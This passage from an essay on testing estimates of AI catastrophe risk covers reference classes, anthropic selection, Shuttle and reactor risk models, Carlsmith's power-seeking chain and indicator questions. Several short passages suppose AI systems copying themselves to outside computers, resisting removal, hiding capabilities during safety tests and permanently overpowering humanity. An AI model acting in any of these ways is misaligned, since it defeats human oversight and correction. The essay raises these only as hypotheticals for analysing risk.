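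titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the line would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion. A similar calculation from deaths caused by AI so far would have fewer data points and would probably give a tiny risk, but it would be about current systems, and the people who are worried are worried about later ones. Records of engineered systems such as nuclear reactors are more detailed, though they also concern machines that people understand much better than advanced AI.

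**Failed predictions of doom.** People have predicted the end of the world many times, and every prediction has failed. Unlike the terrorist attacks, the predicted disasters were large enough to be relevant, and there are enough of them to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance. If each predicted disaster had been an independent case with the same chance of happening, 73 failures would favour 1% over 5% by 20 to 1. But most of the predictions came from scripture or numerology, so their failure is evidence about the reliability of those methods. If we keep only warnings by specialists about a technology in their own field, far fewer cases remain, too few to favour 1% by 20 to 1.

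Past technologies seem the natural reference class to people who see AI as a controllable tool, and displaced species to people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. In Field's survey, these same two views divided the experts. A reference class can therefore seem to support an estimate independently when the same belief produced both.

I would not go as far as Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because their own argument makes similarity a matter of degree.

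 A class that resembles AI only slightly is weak evidence about it, which is still more than none.

Even a poor reference class can limit an estimate. Someone who accepts that AI is no more dangerous than a typical transformative technology can't put the risk above about 26%. Yampolskiy's 99% therefore depends on AI being very different from all ten technologies in the class, which he would say it is. The class also can't support extreme confidence in safety, because getting below 0.1% from the record of technologies alone would take about 3,000 of them. But 1% and 5% both fall well between 0.1% and 26%.

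Another option is to weight several reference classes. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 0.5% if AI turns out to be one more technology and 50% if it is more like the arrival of a superior species. Someone who gives the species comparison a weight of 1% gets an overall risk of about 1%, and someone who gives it 9% gets about 5%. They can't determine the right weight from any frequency, so they still disagree, but they can see that they should be arguing about whether AI will behave like a competitor, since that possibility accounts for about nine-tenths of the 5%.

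### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The long human record is a much better guide for natural hazards, because our ancestors faced the same asteroids and volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to put an upper bound on the chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They ask how high μ could be before 200,000 years of survival became implausible.

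If the chance of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species' survival so far would be a million times less probable than if the chance were negligible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be ten times less probable. Applying the same tenfold standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives 1 in 870,000 a year. Over the 74 years to 2100, these rates amount to extinction probabilities of about 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%.

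Other records fit these limits. Fossils suggest that a typical hominin species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, and the highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit Earth about once every six million years. Supervolcanoes fit less easily, since one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. But the largest eruption of the past two million years was about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

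Asteroids are also the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Astronomers and geologists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones, so they can estimate how often an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Even then, as titotal notes, we can't tell from the record whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

The limits don't apply to man-made risks. They hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or AI is no evidence about the risk they pose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example using Kennedy's odds of nuclear war. If one such war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious yearly limit.

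The limits are still a useful check on risks that are partly natural. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of a natural disease ending humanity above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made disease at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

A 1% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about twice the most cautious limit on all natural risks combined and 12 times the less cautious one. A 5% risk is about ten times the first limit and 60 times the second. Both people therefore already believe that AI is more dangerous than nature, but they can't use the natural record to work out by how much.

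### Can survivors learn from having survived?

A more basic objection to all of these records is that nobody can find a human extinction in their own past, however common such events are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes historical estimates too low. The "shadow" is the set of catastrophes we could not observe because they would have prevented us from existing.

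In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. The probability of an eruption that people survive is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of no eruption is 0.5. Among the survivors, only 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, will find an eruption in their past. If they take this as the eruption rate, their estimate will be too low by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, and the researchers conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

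Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits against this worry. They supposed that a species has to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone can study its history. If that step comes by chance, their most cautious limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, however slow the step is expected to be. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that passed the step before dying out would have done so unusually quickly, so their scientists would find a shorter history than ours.

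The evidence disappears only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed at all. The mistake, on this view, is to take survival for granted and then ask what the rest of the record shows, when survival is itself strong evidence of a low rate. The numbers from the eruption model make this clear. Suppose that 11 periods have passed with one eruption, and compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a true rate of 1 in 11:

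- Given that humanity survived, finding just one eruption favours the rate of 1 in 2 by about 4 to 1. This is the effect behind the shadow.
- The fact that humanity survived all 11 periods favours the rate of 1 in 11 by about 280 to 1.
- Together they favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, exactly as if the eruptions had been harmless.

A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their having reached 100. If she had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a lot. The disagreement is about which of these researchers we resemble. Thomas argues that we resemble the one who chose at random, and imagines Jill, a Martian on a perfectly safe planet who studies the history of Earth. Jill could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence.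 Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

The argument does depend on how people should reason about their own place among all possible observers, which philosophers still dispute. Rose shared *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) on an online forum, where readers tested its argument against the main theories. In one example, the chance of extinction in each period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After humanity survives one period, the probability of the higher risk falls to about 36% on one leading theory. On a rival theory, it falls to 38.5% if there are two inhabited planets. Survival is therefore evidence of lower risk on both theories. It would not be evidence only if we took the date as given and considered only worlds where someone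 is alive at that date. One reader who worked through the example doubted that anyone defends such a theory.

Thomas seems to me to have the better of this argument, and the readers also identified what is right in the original worry.

If a hazard has never struck, its observed frequency is zero, and the true rate can't be lower. This is equally true of rain in a place where it has never rained, and the rule of three and Laplace's rule already allow for it. The same reasoning applies to failed predictions of doom. They are poor evidence about AI because they were so unlike today's warnings, and they are no poorer because nobody could have recorded a correct one.

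Although some have rejected the anthropic shadow, *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts it and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. More troublingly, the paper suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and that a small human action could set it off, like a pin bursting an over-inflated balloon. That would make some man-made risks, such as runaway global warming, higher than they appear.

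Whether survival counts as evidence makes very little difference to the dispute between 1% and 5%. If it counts in full, a year without a catastrophe at constant risk favours the lower estimate by a factor of 1.0006, and if it counts for nothing, the factor is 1. Selection matters even less for a catastrophe short of extinction, such as an AI system killing a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could record it.

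## Risk models checked against observation

Engineers often need to know the probability of a disaster before one has happened, so they calculate it from a model. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate the chance of each and combine the numbers. The result can be far smaller than any past record could support. Observation can overturn such a result much more easily than it can confirm it. If a model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure per trial, one failure in the first few dozen trials is strong evidence against it. By the rule of three, though, it takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the chance is that low.

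### Twenty-four safe flights

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

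All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. This was 99.98% likely on the managers' estimate and 79% likely on the engineers', so the safe flights favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. If those two estimates were the only possibilities, someone who had been 90% sure of the managers' estimate should have ended up 99% sure of the engineers'.

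The Shuttle last flew in 2011. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, gives the final record as 133 successful missions and two losses, the second being Columbia in 2003. If the risk of loss were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be less than one in a million.

The flights could settle this dispute because the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. They are much less useful for choosing between estimates that are close together. If the risk had been constant, the whole 30-year record would favour an estimate of 1% over one of 5% by only about 10 to 1.

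The risk wasn't constant, however. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated it for each stage of the programme, using NASA's latest risk model and everything learned from 30 years of flights. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then fell almost tenfold over the rest of the programme. A newspaper report reproduced by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives the risk as 1 in 9 per flight for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12.

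So the engineers had also been far too optimistic, but nobody could have learned this by counting flights. By the newspaper's figures, there was only a 7% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the early record made the Shuttle look safer than it was. Even including the loss of Challenger, the first 25 flights were almost equally probable under the engineers' estimate and NASA's later one.

The later estimate was higher because the two accidents had revealed dangers that nobody had properly understood. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the risk as if neither accident had happened. They concluded that just before Challenger's last flight, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. Even an analysis done carefully and in good faith would therefore have been wrong by a factor as large as the difference between 1% and 5%.

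The managers' figure did not come from a careful model. Feynman describes a safety officer who looked up the history of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets built with special care might get below 1 in 100. According to Jones, one of NASA's studies found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters, and NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The base rate was a better guide here than engineering judgement because the booster resembled earlier ones.

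### Counting core melts

Nuclear engineers had even less experience to work from when they first estimated the risk of a major accident. In 1957, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts. The commission put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

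The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, used a calculation instead of a poll. Its team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated the probability of each. American reactors of the relevant types had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, a record that could rule out only rates above about 1.5% a year. Benjamin and colleagues report the study's estimate as 1 in 20,000.

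Such calculations depend heavily on whether failures are independent. If each of two cooling pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 900.

By 2014 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. The strength of the evidence for the higher rate depends on which reactors and accidents are counted.

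| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors only | 1 | about 4,000 | 0.2 | 2.2 for 1 in 5,000 |
| All reactors, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 6.7 for 1 in 5,000 |
| All reactors, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 108 for 1 in 5,000 |
| Only melts from causes the study had analysed | 1 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 2.4 for 1 in 20,000 |

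Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, give the total as three to five because the three reactor melts at Fukushima can be counted as one event or as three. The factor of 108 treats them as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. But counting them as one event hides a weakness in the models. Sornette and colleagues say the models examine each reactor as a single unit and so leave out disasters that strike several together.

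One could also argue for counting only American reactors, since Rasmussen's team studied those. That would exclude Chernobyl, which had a very different design. But excluding Fukushima seems too generous to the study, because its reactors were of an American type.

The last row of the table comes from an argument by Benjamin and colleagues. Three Mile Island melted largely because operators lacked adequate instruments, and Chernobyl because they took actions that risk analysts did not then model. Only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, and counting it alone gives one melt in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's estimate. This helps to explain the discrepancy, but the estimate is still inadequate because people living near a reactor need to know the chance of a melt from any cause.

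The record also does not clearly refute the study. The study's accident probabilities had a stated uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, and the worldwide rate is within that range. The world's roughly 440 reactors have added some 5,000 reactor-years since 2014 with no further meltdowns, which reduces the factor of 6.7 to about 3.

The evidence against later models is somewhat stronger. Sornette and colleagues say that in such models, the yearly chance of a large early release of radiation is at most about 1 in 100,000 per reactor. At that rate, we would expect 0.1 to 0.15 such releases in the whole history of nuclear power, but there have been two to four. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more would be about 1%. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers, and add that analysts use these models mainly to find weaknesses in particular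 plants, not to estimate the total risk.

The accident rate being estimated also changed over time. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, and that Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in its records. A total made in 2010, the year before Fukushima, would have included less than half of that damage.

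The 1975 study might have held up better in these comparisons if its summary had been less confident. According to the NRC's own history, the summary presented very low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". By 1977 criticism had led the agency to set up an outside review.

### The asteroid that missed

Observation worked far better for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024. It was roughly 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, then fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% by 24 February.

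Less than a week of observations lowered the probability of an impact from 3.1% to 0.004%, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 800 against an impact. If one person had started at 1% and another at 5%, the same evidence would have taken them to about 0.001% and 0.007%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of five, but both would be too low for the difference to matter.

Astronomers were right to raise the probability before lowering it. A few weeks of observations give only a rough orbit, so they knew only that in 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere in a long, narrow strip of space that included the Earth. The chance of an impact was roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covered. At 3%, the strip was about 33 times as long as the Earth is wide. New observations shortened the strip, so the Earth's share of it grew. Once the strip was short enough to exclude the Earth,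 the probability fell sharply. False alarms usually follow this course, and about 97 in 100 alarms at 3% should be false.

The evidence could be so strong because everyone trusted the same physical model. Astronomers have tested the law of gravity on a vast number of orbits, so they barely disagreed about what a new position meant. The main uncertainty was the asteroid's position and speed, which telescopes could measure again on the next clear night. Those measurements helped show, seven years in advance, whether the asteroid would hit.

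People who disagree about AI have plenty of measurements but no agreed law that connects them to a catastrophe decades later.

### Miles without a death

No physical law predicts how often driverless cars will cause deaths, but the rate can be estimated from the many miles they drive. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles are needed. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher.

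Showing that self-driving cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, an 80% chance of demonstrating it would require about 11 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 500 years to cover that distance.

Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven about 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by September 2025 and nearly 200 million by early 2026. At the human rate, 200 million miles would produce about 2.2 deaths, so cars only as safe as human drivers would still have an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death.

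At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025, though neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault. As with Fukushima, the result depends on how events are counted. If both deaths count, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million. Excluding them is reasonable only if the human rate also excludes deaths in which the driver was not at fault, and that lower rate would require more miles.

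The mileage can show much more about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are far more common. Waymo's own comparison over the 127 million miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. This is good evidence that the cars are safer in general. To conclude that they also cause 90% fewer deaths, we would have to assume that deaths fall in proportion to injuries. That assumption might be wrong if the cars avoid ordinary collisions but occasionally make a strange and deadly mistake.

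The software also changed over the course of these miles. A new version might fix one fault and introduce another, so early miles are weaker evidence about the current car than miles driven on its current software. Still, the question seems answerable. About 340 million miles without a death would give odds of 20 to 1 that the car is five times safer than a human driver rather than equally safe, and a large fleet can drive that far in a few years.

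### When the model itself is wrong

A model's answer is only as good as the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg turned this into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. When that probability is tiny, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter much more.

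Ord and colleagues apply this to the fear that a particle collider, such as the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might create something that destroys the Earth. Suppose a safety report estimates the risk at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such reports has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in 10,000 if this report is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure. As a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail, they note that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, and treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted.

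Some confident calculations have failed. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the explosion.

The formula doesn't show that the collider is dangerous. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and the chance that a new machine will destroy the planet is low to begin with. Independent arguments also strengthen the case for safety. Physicists had theoretical reasons to expect no danger, and they also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the dense stars they also strike. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million.

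Benjamin and colleagues measured how much risk the models of engineered systems had missed by comparing the total risk early in each programme with the part that came from known causes. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. They put it at between four and ten times for reactors. The two were about equal for the Delta rocket, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that failed.

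These ratios suggest that when a model gives a 1% risk for a new technology built in a hurry, the real risk is likely to be several per cent. But the correction applies to models that add up known faults in a tested design. Estimates of AI risk usually already include a lot of guesswork about unknown dangers, so multiplying them by five would count some of those dangers twice.

Model error also affects a 1% estimate differently from a one-in-a-billion estimate. A flaw in the collider argument can hardly make the risk lower, but the risk from AI could be well above or well below 1%. If someone is 80% confident in a model that gives 1%, her overall estimate will be 5% if she thinks the risk is 21% when the model is wrong, and 1% if she thinks it is still 1%. Her estimate therefore depends on what she would believe without the model, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

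### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

The best-known model of AI risk multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith published it in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimating the risk at about 5% by 2070, and later raised the estimate to about 10%. In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, who has a background in health economics, adapted the chain and used it to survey 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk.

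| Step | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Building sufficiently advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | assumed, with no date |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | not included | 62.5% |
| Systems meet conditions in which they could do, or do, great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
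| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 57.0% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% |

Bates's figures are *geometric means of the odds*, which average the logarithms of people's odds and so give something close to a typical answer. Bates then simulated 5,000 chains, each time picking a random respondent's answer to every step and multiplying the six numbers. More than half the chains gave a risk below 3%, and the typical value was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk was probably much lower than most people in the field believed.

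But the same 42 people's answers can produce almost any figure in the dispute, depending on how they are combined.

| Way of combining the answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Typical answer when asked directly for the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Typical answers to each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Mean of each person's own product | 17.3% |
| Mean of the random chains | 9.6% |
| Typical value of each person's own product | 2.3% |
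| Typical value of the random chains | 1.6% |

The typical values are low because one small probability in a chain keeps the whole product small. If one step has a probability of 2%, the product can't exceed 2%, however likely the other steps are. As titotal notes, multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce results spread over orders of magnitude, most of them small and a few very large.

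Suppose, for example, that each of six steps has a probability of either 100% or 20%, and that both values are equally likely. If the steps are unrelated, the median product of the six probabilities is 0.8%, but the mean is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore appear to disagree because one reports the median, about 1%, and the other reports the mean, about 5%.

Only the mean is the probability of the catastrophe, just as the forecaster who thought 1% and 5% equally likely had a probability of 3%. Bates's 1.6% describes a typical chain, so it shouldn't be compared with someone else's 5% chance of catastrophe. We may well live in a world where the risk is very low, as Bates's essay says, but the possibility that it is high raises the overall probability, which is the number to use when deciding what to do now.

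The mean depends in turn on whether the steps are correlated. In the example, suppose that one hidden fact, such as whether advanced AI is controllable, makes all six steps certain or all six unlikely. The uncertainty about each individual step is unchanged, but the mean rises from 4.7% to 50%. Bates's random chains remove any such correlation by combining one person's answer for a step with another person's answer for the next. Multiplying each person's own answers preserves it, which is probably much of the reason that this method gives a mean of 17.3% rather than 9.6%.

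titotal gives an example of a chain that failed. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, on the grounds that he had six stages to survive and a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and the likeliest mistake was to ignore that a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also likely to survive the later ones. One surprising result can't prove that the method was bad, but it is what we would expect if the stages were strongly related.

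The choice of steps can also change the answer, even when beliefs about the world stay the same. Bates's chain includes a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, with a probability of 62.5%. This step lowers the product only because the essay is about AI that escapes control, and so excludes deliberate destruction from its total. Without the step, the product would be about 30%.

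A longer chain tends to give a lower answer, because people rarely put any step close enough to 100%. In Bates's survey, the product of the steps was about a fifth below the direct answer, and about a quarter below among the 14 people who called themselves experts. Listing what has to go right can have the opposite effect. If humanity needs six things to go well and each has a 90% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 47%. Both kinds of list are legitimate ways to break up the problem, but neither is neutral.

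The main advantage of a chain of steps is that it divides a question nobody can check into several that people might be able to check. We can observe whether companies manage to build advanced systems and whether they have strong reasons to use them. Researchers can partly test how hard it is to make such systems safe, though only on those that exist. Whether losing power permanently would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values, which no experiment will answer.

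The step in which AI overpowers humanity is the hardest to test, because a full trial would be the catastrophe itself. It also seems to matter most. The self-described experts gave it 75.9%, against 57.0% for the whole sample, and this difference explained most of the gap between their overall estimates. In Bates's simulations, this step was among those that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

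Suppose two people accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except this one. One gives it 40% and the other 8%, so they put the overall risk at 5.1% and 1.0%. If advanced AI then arrives and everyone has strong incentives to use it, the first two steps become certain. Their estimates rise to 9.9% and 2.0%, so both have learned something important but still disagree by a factor of five.

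## Evidence from events short of catastrophe

Nobody can fully test whether AI could overpower humanity, but smaller events might provide evidence. If an AI system copied itself onto outside computers and resisted removal, people would learn something about the danger long before any catastrophe. An *indicator question* is about such an event. It resolves soon, and its answer should change someone's estimate of the probability of a later catastrophe.

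### How an indicator moves an estimate

Suppose two people put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and 5%. They agree that an AI system has a 60% chance of copying itself in this way by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Each person's odds of catastrophe would then triple if an AI system did this by 2030, and halve if none did.

| | Person at 1% | Person at 5% |
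|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The gap between them grows from 4 percentage points to almost 11 if the event happens, and shrinks to about 2 if it doesn't.

The two people give the event almost the same probability, so its occurrence would favour the higher estimate over the lower by a factor of only 1.08. It would be a serious warning to both but hardly any evidence about which of them had been right. An indicator can help settle that only if the two give it clearly different probabilities, for instance because one thinks AI systems will seldom resist control and the other thinks they usually will.

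The average in the last row always equals the starting estimate. The rules of probability require a person's estimate today to be the average of the estimates she might have after the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. So nobody can expect, on balance, to become more worried. Someone who is sure that next year's news will raise her estimate from 1% to 5% already has reason to say 5%.

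The same rule limits large changes in estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can see at most a 20% chance that she will later put it at 5%, because 20% of 5% is already 1%. Someone at 5% could think it 96% likely that she will drop to 1%, provided that the other 4% of cases would make her certain of catastrophe. If the two ever agree, it is therefore more likely to be after quiet news than after alarming news.

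If the two agree about what the event would mean, each should also expect the other to come slightly closer. In the example, the person at 1% expects the other's estimate to average 4.8% once the answer is known, and the person at 5% expects the other's to average 1.04%.

### Reading the same sign differently

Suppose the person at 1% thinks an early scare would lead governments to restrict the technology, so the event would halve the odds of catastrophe instead of tripling them. If it happens, her estimate falls to 0.5% and her opponent's rises to 13.6%. Both have reasoned consistently from what they believed, but their estimates differ by a factor of 27 instead of 5.

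Shared evidence can also move people's estimates apart because some of them had already taken it into account. After the Harvard talk, for instance, people in Kestin and Soares' poll who already knew the subject well tended to give lower estimates than newcomers, although the two groups had started out level.

A famous theorem seems to imply that such differences will disappear. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who watch the same endless series of events, neither of whom gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. They proved that each person should be certain that the gap between their forecasts of everything still to come will shrink toward zero.

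People with estimates of 1% and 5% can easily meet that condition, but the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Thousands of years without a catastrophe might have to pass before the evidence strongly favoured the lower estimate. The theorem also concerns forecasts of what both people will observe, so it doesn't guarantee agreement about a hidden fact, such as whether AI systems are dangerous, unless the observations would eventually reveal that fact.

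If people know exactly how often each signal appears when a claim is true and when it is false, an endless series of signals will bring them to agree about the claim. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that even a vanishingly small doubt about those frequencies can leave a large and permanent disagreement. Whether it does depends on how each person spreads that doubt over the ways the signals could mislead.

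Suppose our two people watch thousands of safety tests. Both expect alarming behaviour in 70% of tests if AI is dangerous and 30% if it is safe, and each allows a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the tests. Alarming behaviour appears in 50% of the tests. Neither expected rate can explain this over so many tests, so their conclusions now depend on how dangerous each thinks AI is if they have misunderstood the tests.

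The person who started at 1% thinks contrived tests often provoke harmless systems, and so considers a result near 50% three times as likely with safe AI as with dangerous AI if the tests are misleading. The person who started at 5% thinks dangerous systems often hide what they can do, and so, under the same condition, considers that result three times as likely with dangerous AI. Their estimates become 0.3% and 13.6%. A million more tests would only confirm the 50%, which neither of them disputes. Reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.01% wouldn't help either, since the result would still rule out the main theory.

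This is close to the real situation with AI. Nobody has watched a series of civilisations build advanced AI and recorded which warning signs came before disasters, so people have to rely on their own assumptions about which signs predict disaster.

### Eight weeks of looking for a test

The best attempt to find indicators that both sides would accept is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which ran in April and May 2023, after the 2022 tournament had failed to bring its two sides into agreement.

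The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. They matched the sceptics with 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

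For eight weeks the participants read, posted on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls. The calls took place every two weeks, and each participant had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists.

They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

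| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The medians still differed by a factor of about 170, far more than the fivefold difference between 1% and 5%. However, the organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, and at the end the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant had almost the same estimate.

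#### Measuring what a question is worth

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for indicators and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on four of them. They estimated the probability of the indicator event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

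They used two measures to compare the questions. The *value of information* is how far someone expects the answer to move her own estimate. With C for the indicator event and U for the catastrophe, it is:

value = P(C) × D(C) + P(not C) × D(not C)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her estimate of U after that answer and her estimate now. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a share of what she would gain from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen. In the self-copying example, the person whose estimate is 1% would gain about 7% as much from the question as from the oracle, and the person whose estimate is 5% would gain about 9% as much.

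The *value of discrimination* is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once both learn the answer to a question. A negative value means the disagreement should grow. The organisers calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

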